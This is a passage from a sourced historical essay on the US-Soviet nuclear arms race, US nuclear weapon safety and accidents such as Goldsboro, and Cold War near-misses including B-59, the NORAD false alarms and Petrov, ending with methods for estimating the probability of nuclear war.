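But the committee wanted the government to declassify enough about the Super to make a public statement. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity, and would have exploited it. Beria was suspicious even of his own spies when their information seemed too good. A presidential speech renouncing a bomb of unlimited power might have made him start a programme as fast as Truman's announcement did.

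Sakharov's testimony deserves weight because he worked at the centre of the programme and had no wish to flatter the Soviet government when he wrote. But he was a 28-year-old physicist when Truman decided, and he had no part in Stalin's decisions. He also described his outlook at the time as "practically a mirror image" of Teller's, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*. His account makes a joint renunciation under Stalin very unlikely. It weakens York's argument much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint and still found that the United States would have been safe.

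The Americans led at nearly every step in the development of the hydrogen bomb, often without meaning to, and the Soviets followed quickly. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually, but American restraint would probably have delayed it by a few years, at little risk to the United States.

### The bomber and missile gaps

During the 1950s the American arsenal grew far faster than the Soviet one. Holloway puts the total explosive power of the American arsenal at about 70 megatons in 1953 and at thousands of megatons four years later. He thinks the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many weapons as the United States for most of the decade, though he has no good Soviet figures after about 1954. Yet many Americans believed their country was falling behind, first in bombers and then in missiles.

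Haydn Belfield sets the American estimates beside the actual numbers in *Are you really in a race?*, relying for the missiles on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND:

| | American estimate of Soviet force | Actual Soviet force | American force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, mid-1950s | hundreds | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, 93 ever built | more than 2,500 by 1957 |
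| ICBMs, 1961 | several hundred | 4 | about 40 |

The fear of missiles had some basis. The Soviets successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957, 15 months before the Americans did, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. If they had built several hundred missiles, they might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and with them the American ability to retaliate. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In November 1957 the Gaither Report, a secret study for Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap.

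The Soviets had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up. American intelligence established this only in 1961, when it found just four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site. Ellsberg found the number hard to reconcile with the belief that had guided his work, that the Soviet government was bent on world conquest. Khrushchev had let pass the few years in which he might have disarmed the United States, and Ellsberg reasoned that a government seeking world conquest would have used them.

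Belfield estimates that the mistake brought the American missile force forward by about five years. This seems too high for the missile's development, since the Americans were already trying to launch long-range missiles in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither Report. It is more plausible for how quickly they deployed the missiles. The mistake also cannot explain the eventual size of the force, because the government knew by the autumn of 1961 that it was ahead by ten to one and still went on to build 1,000 ICBMs.

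In these years the Americans were largely responding to their own overestimates of Soviet forces. Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's bluffing were partly to blame, because they hid Soviet weakness and encouraged the Americans to assume strength. Albert Wohlstetter's finding that American forecasts were too low could also be right, because it concerns the Soviet build-up of the 1960s, which came after the scare.

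### The Soviet build-up after 1962

In October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech that there was no missile gap, so the Soviets knew their bluff had failed. After the Cuban missile crisis a year later, Soviet leaders decided to match the United States in number of weapons. Holloway says they wanted status more than the ability to destroy particular targets, because they believed the Americans would treat them as equals only once they had as many weapons or slightly more.

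By 1972, when the two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic arms, the Soviets had overtaken the Americans. They had gone up to about 1,600 ICBMs and 62 missile submarines, while the Americans had stopped at 1,000 and 40, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. This is the history behind Harold Brown's remark that the Soviets built whether the Americans built or cut.

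Brown was right that American restraint in numbers did not stop the Soviet build-up, but this is poor evidence that the Soviets were not reacting to the United States. A country that is far behind and wants equality will keep building after its rival stops. The Americans also kept improving their forces after they stopped adding launchers. In the 1970s they put several warheads on many of their missiles, which kept them ahead in ballistic missile warheads for some years.

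The Soviet wish for equality explains the build-up of the 1960s better than it explains what followed. The Soviet warhead total kept rising long after it had passed the American one, and the defence industry's need for steady work probably explains that later growth better than anything Washington did. Brown was less sure of Soviet motives than his famous line suggests. In a 1977 interview reported in NZPA's *Soviet defence build-up ‘may mislead leaders’*, he said there was a danger that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war, but he could not say whether this was their doctrine and was not sure their own political leaders knew.

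### What depended on America being first

American first possession most clearly affected the timing of the arms race. It turned a small Soviet project into an emergency effort in 1945, and Soviet scientists learned from spies and American tests which weapons were possible.

Americans, like the Soviets, tended to rush to catch up. Truman reacted to the Soviet atomic bomb much as Stalin had to the American one. If Stalin had built the bomb first, the United States would almost certainly have started a crash programme and, being richer, would probably have overtaken him. American wealth and fear of the Red Army contributed more than a four-year head start to the huge arsenal that the Soviets set out to match after 1962. Soviet secrecy would also have made a Soviet lead harder to measure and, judging by the missile gap, Americans would have overestimated it.

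The hydrogen bomb is the strongest reason to think that it could have mattered which country was ahead. In 1950 the United States had so many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union that it could have held back without much risk, and its advisers were free to recommend this. Truman heard their case and decided against it. There was no similar debate in Moscow. Holloway finds no sign of moral concern about the hydrogen bomb among Soviet weapons scientists until the test of November 1955, after which Kurchatov said that these weapons could never be used. If the Soviet Union had been ahead, Stalin would probably never have heard the case for restraint.

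## Whether the first nuclear power made its weapons and command systems safe

The sixth premise of the "better us first" argument is that the first country to build the bomb handled its weapons carefully and kept them from exploding by accident or without orders. By 1967 the arms race had left the United States with more than 31,000 nuclear warheads to store, move and keep ready.

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents and states that none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. No later accident has caused one either. People disagree about how much of this record is due to engineering and how much to luck.

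### Always and never

American leaders wanted weapons that would always work when a president ordered an attack and would never go off through accident, mistake or malice. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for most safety devices in American weapons, made a film about this always/never requirement and describes the film in *Always/Never*.

Safety and reliability conflict because every safety device is one more part that can fail when the weapon is needed. Suppose a bomb works 99 times in 100, and engineers add a lock that opens properly 99 times in 100. The bomb now works only about 98 times in 100 (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). Safety measures can also delay the weapon's use. A bomb stored in pieces cannot cause a nuclear explosion in a warehouse fire, but its crew may not be able to assemble it before the enemy's missiles arrive.

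### Bombs kept in pieces

The Hiroshima bomb used a propellant charge to fire one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another. A crash on take-off could have set off the charge and caused a nuclear explosion. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the bomb, had seen bombers crash on Tinian, the island they flew from, so he waited until after take-off to load the propellant in the bomb bay.

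In most later bombs, a sphere of high explosive compressed a core of plutonium or uranium. Until the late 1950s, crews usually kept this core, or capsule, apart from the explosive and inserted it on the way to the target. In 1950, three aircraft crashed with bombs on board and two others dropped theirs in emergencies. The high explosive went off in four of these five accidents, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because none of the bombs had a live capsule in place.

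The bombs were less safe after assembly. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports later calculations that some early models would have fallen well short of modern safety standards once the capsule was in. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety for three decades, also saw a training exercise in the early 1950s in which a technician noticed a fault and pulled out the arming plug to make the warhead safe. This fired the dummy detonators. In a real warhead, the detonators would have set off hundreds of pounds of high explosive and killed the crew.

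Preparing these weapons took a long time. According to Stevens, the armed services did not mind, because they expected much more warning of an enemy attack than they needed.

### Sealed weapons

In the late 1950s the United States began to build weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside. These weapons exposed workers to less radiation and were ready to use immediately. Crews no longer had to do the delicate job of inserting a capsule of nuclear material in flight, and long-range missiles became practical, since a capsule could not be inserted after launch. But sealed weapons lacked the near-absolute protection of keeping the nuclear material somewhere else.

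Military leaders played down the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. According to *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk a "negligible factor", and an officer told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a crash could scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion.

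Others in the Pentagon had arrived at very different odds. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a 1950s study that assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as great earthquakes. It recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs. Another study's figures for weapons loaded onto aircraft implied a one in five chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every decade, and a 100 percent chance for an atomic bomb. A 1959 Sandia report concluded that safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the country wanted weapons ready for use.

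Engineers tried to replace the lost protection by making weapons one-point safe, meaning that if the high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the core is not squeezed evenly enough to produce a significant nuclear explosion. They also fitted environmental sensing devices, switches that close only when they detect conditions such as the acceleration of a launch.

The sensing devices came about almost by accident. After Sputnik, Stevens and his supervisor, Robert Peurifoy, had seven months to develop the electrical system for a missile warhead. They left out the usual arm/safe switch, reasoning that the warhead would stay inert until the missile sent it two signals in flight. An Air Force safety group then pointed out that anyone who knew the circuits could set off a full nuclear explosion with a little equipment and time. Peurifoy quickly added a switch that responded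 to launch, and by August 1959 the Air Force had received kits for adding it to existing warheads. The Army, which was to use the same warhead, objected that the device might interfere with arming. Sandia's name for such devices, "goofproofers", added to the resistance. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

### Goldsboro, 1961

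On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. The plane was on airborne alert, a programme that kept some armed bombers flying so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Three of the eight crew members died. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

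One of the bombs went through almost the whole sequence of a real attack:

1. The twisting aircraft pulled out safety pins that a crew member was supposed to remove from the cockpit with a cord.
2. As the bomb fell, it pulled free of a cable, which started a generator that gave the bomb its own power.
3. Pressure switches operated, a parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. The batteries for the firing circuit came on.
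5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The signal did not reach the detonators because an arm/safe switch was still set to "safe". The crew would normally have moved it with a 28-volt signal from the cockpit. Parker Jones, a safety official at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and found that it had defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe.

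That switch was not very dependable. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which engineers say that switches of this type had operated inadvertently in about 30 other incidents. A short circuit or a bored crew member playing with the controls could supply the 28 volts. We cannot turn the 30 cases into a probability without knowing how many flights they came from, but they show that the switch could fail in ordinary service, let alone in an aircraft that was breaking up.

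The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never came on. Investigators found that the impact had turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" but had also broken the contacts, so the switch could not have carried the signal. A 1987 Sandia review says that this bomb's high explosive detonated, while the Pentagon's list says that no explosion occurred. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, is still in the ground. The Air Force dug to 50 feet in the waterlogged field, gave up, and bought the right to prevent others from digging there.

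One engineer in the film says that, in a sense, the first bomb worked exactly as designed, since a safety device did stop the explosion. But having four devices gave less protection than it seems. If each had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 accidents. At Goldsboro they were not independent, because the break-up and fall of the aircraft defeated three of them at once. Pressure switches and timers respond to an accidental drop as they would to an attack, so the bomb effectively had only one safety device against this kind of accident.

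Wellerstein estimates that a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro would have spread fatal levels of fallout over nearly 1,000 square miles. The 1959 Sandia report had also warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war. Robert McNamara, who had become defense secretary just before the crash, told officials in 1963 that the country had escaped an explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". He described a second crash, in Texas, as equally close, though historians have had more trouble establishing what he meant.

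### The standards of 1968

On 17 January 1966, five years after Goldsboro, a B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares. The high explosive in at least two of its four bombs went off on impact with the ground, scattering plutonium. Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States and did not recover a bomb from the sea until April. Two years later, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs. The cleanup took four months. The Air Force ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, partly because of the accidents, but also because the flights were expensive and the country now had missiles that could survive an attack.

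In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic weapons, set the limits that are still essentially in force. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, and Weaver give them as follows:

| Situation | Highest acceptable probability of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling, before the arming signal | 1 in a billion per weapon over its lifetime |
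| A fire, crash or other accident, before the arming signal | 1 in a million per weapon in each accident |
| High explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million |

A nuclear explosion here means one stronger than four pounds of TNT. Under the safety limits, the chance of any nuclear explosion should be no more than one in 10,000, even if 100 weapons each went through a serious accident.

Sandia tested what happened to individual parts in severe accidents, because no laboratory can burn or crash millions of bombs to check a probability of one in a million. The results surprised even its safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and switches closed under impact.

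The engineers then developed an approach they called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. They put the detonators inside a metal barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A switch in the barrier, called a strong link, opens the way only for a signal unlike any that lightning, a battery or a short circuit would produce. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate, which fails in a fire before the barrier does. To limit failures to one in a million accidents, designers can combine two safety systems that each fail no more than once in 1,000. The two systems have to be different enough that one accident is unlikely to defeat both, which was not true of the devices at Goldsboro.

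Designers also used insensitive high explosive in some weapons. Fire or impact is much less likely to set it off, which reduces the risk of both a nuclear explosion and the scattering of plutonium.

### How long the old weapons stayed

Walske's limits applied to new and rebuilt weapons, so the armed forces kept thousands of older ones. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. To support the letter, Sandia's engineers showed officials a board covered with burned and crushed weapon parts. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer then at the Pentagon, answered, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

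Another review could not establish how unsafe the old weapons were. Senior officials decided they could keep studying the problem and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones, since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. Sandia engineers then singled out four weapons as urgent, including the B28, the type of bomb that fell on Palomares. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

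Older weapons remained in service after that. In September 1980 a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet and punctured a fuel tank. About eight hours later the fuel exploded, killing one man and injuring 21 others. The nuclear warhead remained intact.

Until 1990, bombers on runway alert still carried SRAM missiles, whose warheads worried safety engineers. By then the directors of the weapons laboratories had testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* had reported on the problem. *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report to Congress by Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), noted that the government had temporarily taken the missiles off the bombers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney made the removal permanent at the end of the year, 22 years after Walske's letter and 16 after Fowler's.

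New weapons were not always as safe as engineers could make them. In the 1980s, safety experts wanted the W88 warhead for submarine missiles to use insensitive explosive, which is less likely to detonate in an accident. The Navy refused because the extra weight would have shortened the missile's range or reduced the number of warheads it could carry.

### Who could use the weapons

As long as the capsules were kept separate from the bombs, the government could give the bombs to soldiers and the capsules to civilians. The first national storage sites were on military bases, but the custodian of the capsules was a fairly junior employee of the Atomic Energy Commission. To use the bombs, the president would have told the commission's chairman to release the capsules. From late 1954 the armed services ran additional storage sites themselves, to keep more weapons ready near the forces that would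 use them. Once sealed weapons came into use, civilians no longer had a separate capsule to withhold.

The president also gave up some control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use them in an emergency if they could not reach him. He had reason to do so, because an enemy might otherwise avoid retaliation by destroying Washington first. But the instructions increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war, including by misreading an accident. McNamara opposed such delegation in 1963 partly for that reason. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (2014) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, as saying that extensive delegation lasted throughout the Cold War.

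Control was weakest in Europe, where the United States had put nuclear bombs on allied aircraft. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited a West German air base with members of Congress. Agnew asked a young American sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran to their aircraft and took off without permission. The sentry did not know, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

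In 1958 Fred Iklé, a researcher at RAND, suggested putting a lock inside the warhead. Sandia developed the idea into the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons assigned to NATO forces. With a PAL installed, a pilot or guard who seized one of these weapons would still need the code to arm it.

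The armed services were slower to accept such controls on the long-range forces that mattered most in an all-out war. According to Blair, Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977, and two members of a launch crew could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. The Navy long insisted that some of its weapons have a removable part that the local commander would keep until he needed it, but it rejected this for submarine missiles because of the delay. A safety review of one such missile, the Polaris A-3, found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it by tampering with the shields around its circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay, an Atomic Energy Commission official, thought they were inadequate, and Walske agreed. The Navy then had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

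Blair concluded that the command of the most destructive American weapons had leaned "much more strongly toward always" than toward never, meaning that it put the ability to launch when ordered ahead of preventing an unauthorised launch. His conclusion fits the order in which the government installed locks. It put them on weapons in allied countries 15 years before it put them on its own long-range missiles, though an unauthorised launch of the long-range missiles would have been far more likely to start an all-out war.

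### Soviet practice and the sharing of safety methods

The Soviet Union seems to have taken the opposite approach, at least at first. Through the 1950s and into the 1960s, it usually stored warheads away from its missiles and bombers, with special units that answered to Moscow rather than to local commanders. Its bombers did not fly regular armed patrols like the one that ended at Goldsboro. Blair, who later studied both systems, thought Soviet safeguards against unauthorised launch were in some ways stricter than the American ones.

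The Soviet government kept warheads apart from its missiles because it distrusted its own officers, and because its early missiles took so long to prepare that fetching a warhead added little delay, not because it valued safety more. Still, the practice is evidence against the assumption that a dictatorship would have controlled its bombs less tightly than the United States did. A deliberate attack ordered by a ruler like Stalin is a separate danger that locks can't prevent.

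How well the weapons themselves withstood accidents is harder to compare, because the Soviet government published nothing like the Pentagon's list. McNamara guessed in 1963 that the Soviets were spending less than the Americans to prevent an accidental launch. Serious Soviet accidents included the loss of the submarine K-219, which sank in the Atlantic with its nuclear missiles after an explosion in a missile tube in October 1986. No Soviet weapon is known to have caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

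The United States could also make other countries' weapons safer by sharing what it had learned, but it shared unevenly. It worked closely with Britain, and in 1963 the two countries carried out joint field tests of how plutonium spreads. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described permissive action links (PALs) in a public speech, partly hoping the Soviets would adopt something similar. After the Cold War, Americans helped Russia protect its warheads in transport and storage. But in the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with PALs.

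*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that passing on complex safety technology requires engineers from both countries to work together and possibly reveal secrets about their weapons. This takes a good deal of trust, so the rivals whose accidents Americans had most reason to fear were the hardest to help. For example, McNaughton could explain in a speech why a lock was a good idea, but he could not explain how to build one into a Soviet warhead.

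### Luck or engineering

Weapons engineers can point to a long record without an accidental nuclear explosion. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called it "perfect" after 45 years. They can also show that weapons became safer, from the removable capsule to the strong link.

The journalist Eric Schlosser argues in *Command and Control* (2013) that luck played a large part in the nuclear safety record. Scott Sagan had reached a similar view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compared two theories of dangerous technology. One holds that well-run organisations can make it very safe by adding backups and learning from mistakes. The other holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and that organisations often hide mistakes rather than learn from them. Sagan had expected the nuclear record to support the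 first theory, but found more support for the second.

The backup for the warning system at Thule created a danger of its own. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near the base at all hours to watch a radar station meant to warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed it. But the B-52 carried hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded when the plane crashed, the Air Force might have lost the station and the aircraft at the same moment, just as it expected to in a Soviet attack.

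The accident list cannot settle the argument, because it is too short. At most 16 of the 32 accidents involved a complete weapon with its nuclear material in place. In the others the capsule was missing or not inserted, or there were only parts. If the chance of a nuclear explosion in each of those 16 accidents had been 17 percent, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of getting through them all without one:

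0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

The record therefore makes a risk much above 17 percent per accident unlikely. It is consistent with any lower figure, so it cannot establish that the risk was anywhere near as low as one in a million.

A longer list of accidents would help only a little. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace how the official count grew from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and note that it still omits four accidents with Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968. Even if all 1,200 had been complete and in real danger, which they were not, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.25 percent per weapon, 2,500 times Walske's limit.

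The engineering evidence is more informative than the count, and it supports different answers for different periods. Schlosser and Sagan have the better case about the sealed weapons of 1958 to 1968. Sandia's own tests later showed that those weapons could behave unpredictably in a fire, and at Goldsboro a large nuclear explosion depended on the position of one unreliable switch. The engineers are more persuasive about modern weapons, because the protection no longer depends on a switch that 28 stray volts can move. There are also far fewer weapons now, and bombers no longer patrol with them.

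The organisations that handle the weapons have not become as reliable as the hardware. In 2007 the Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake and left them unguarded for hours. The following year a maintenance crew opened a missile silo in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and found that a fire had broken out there five days earlier.

### Whether racing delayed the fixes

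Because the United States had the bomb first, it had some years in which it could keep its weapons safe with little loss of readiness. No enemy could reach American cities quickly, so crews could store the nuclear capsules apart from the bombs. The Soviet bomb of 1949 did not change this at once, but by the late 1950s the Air Force expected to have only minutes to get its bombers off the ground. The United States gave up separate storage, its best safety measure, mainly because it had a rival.

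Haste then affected the design of the replacements. When Delfred Olson, a Sandia engineer, reported trouble with a safety switch for a new bomb in the 1950s, a vice president told him that missing the delivery date was unacceptable. Stevens understood this to mean that some loss of safety was acceptable. Olson's group corrected the fault in time. The missile warhead that went ahead without an arm/safe switch was a product of the rush after Sputnik, during the missile-gap scare. At about the same time, the armed services also declined at first to pay for a redesigned cockpit control that made it harder to arm a bomb by mistake.

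During the 1950s, the United States put armed bombers on alert and accepted the accidents that followed, despite a roughly tenfold lead in weapons. Having more weapons also meant moving and guarding more of them, which created more chances for something to go wrong.

Some fixes came sooner because of Cold War rivalry. The government could afford large weapons laboratories because of the Cold War, and it would have had less reason to develop PALs without nuclear weapons in Europe. But the engineers usually knew how to fix a problem well before the armed services agreed to the fix, and the delay was longest for weapons on high alert. The ban on SRAMs came in 1990, when the Cold War was ending and the Air Force had much less reason to keep them on the runway.

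## Near-misses and estimates of the chance of nuclear war

A false alarm or a panicked order could have started a war with thousands of hydrogen bombs, so this danger adds much more to the expected toll than the accidental explosion of a single bomb, which could have devastated a region. No such war happened, but a few near-misses, events that could have led to nuclear use but did not, give some idea of how likely it was.

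### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The Soviet Union had also sent four diesel submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships and aircraft found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface.

There are two main versions of what followed. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board, gave one to Mozgovoi for *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would die but sink all the Americans. Savitsky then controlled his temper and, after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, decided to surface.

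Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft were flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shining searchlights and firing cannon. Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer, according to the National Security Archive, which collected these accounts.

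Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public account, a 1997 talk translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. He said only that a commander could have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or past it. The director of the National Security Archive told reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That goes too far, since Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond to the loss of a ship. But in both versions, an exhausted captain came very close to launching the first nuclear attack since Nagasaki.

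### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike, as did screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Test software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. Journalists reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

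During the NORAD false alarm of November 9, 1979, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, showed no missiles. In a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that they had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings.

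Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data was taken for real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer processed a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Generals were supervising both tests, so everyone recognised the errors quickly.

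A different fault caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of attacking missiles, normally zero, to check that the lines worked. A faulty chip costing 46 cents began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the night of 3 June from declassified documents:

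- **2:25 a.m.** Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200.
- **2:27.** Its duty controller sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **2:28.** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **2:39.** The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts, all of which soon conclude that the data are false.
- **2:49.** He raises it to a threat assessment conference anyway, and the Pacific command's airborne post takes off two minutes later.
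- **2:58.** The last alert ends.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that a military aide, William Odom, once woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called back to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, but Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980. A record in the Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) shows that Odom himself took a call on 3 October 1979 about a single missile off Oregon. Gates may have combined several alarms into one story.

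Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms and concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right that starting an engine is a long way from launching an attack. But Podvig's timeline shows that officers followed their checklists for half an hour even though the sensors had shown nothing from the start. He thinks the assumption that the Soviets might attack at any minute shaped the checklists and the officers' judgement.

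### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellites were unreliable. Chatham House thinks he relied on intuition and may not have known how ambiguous the data were.

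Petrov could not launch anything, although he has become known as another man who saved the world. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. Podvig told Russia Matters, a site on American-Russian relations, that the standard procedure is to wait for actual nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If the Soviet Union followed it in 1983, silence from Petrov would at worst have led to a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. His judgement still mattered, because nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done that tense autumn if every officer below them had confirmed an attack.

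On 25 January 1995 Russian radar picked up a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier, but the news apparently never reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

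Others doubt that Yeltsin was involved that day. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Several people had reason to dramatise the event, because the war in Chechnya was embarrassing Russia and the forces that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover. R. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the launch had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum. The rocket seems the least dangerous of these cases, since it was a single object flying away from Russia in a quiet year.

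### From incidents to a probability

To turn such events into a probability, analysts count the triggers, estimate the chance that each one escalates through every later step, and multiply. Hart and Goldwater's figures for the 18 months to June 1980 show how quickly the numbers fall:

| Level of American response | Times it happened |
|---|---|
| Routine conference on a sensor reading or adjustment | 3,703 |
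| Conference on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, with senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. Suppose one in 100 would have gone on to the president, and one president in ten would then have ordered a launch in the few minutes available. The yearly chance of war from an American false alarm is then

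2.7 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0027, or about 0.27 percent.

Only the first number comes from the records. If one in ten conferences reached the president, the estimate would be 2.7 percent a year, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be 0.027 percent. Four conferences that all stopped short of the president are too few to show which rate is right. Even if each had a 53 percent chance of reaching him, there would be a one in 20 chance that all four stopped short (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

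Researchers have used the same method for future crises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports three workshops at which 36 experts and forecasters read about imaginary clashes in 2029, each with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of each further step once the previous one had happened: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Their estimates differed enormously, mainly because they disagreed about how escalation works. Such differences grow when the estimates are multiplied. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance gets 3 percent for all five, while someone who gives each step 20 percent gets 0.03 percent, about 100 times less.

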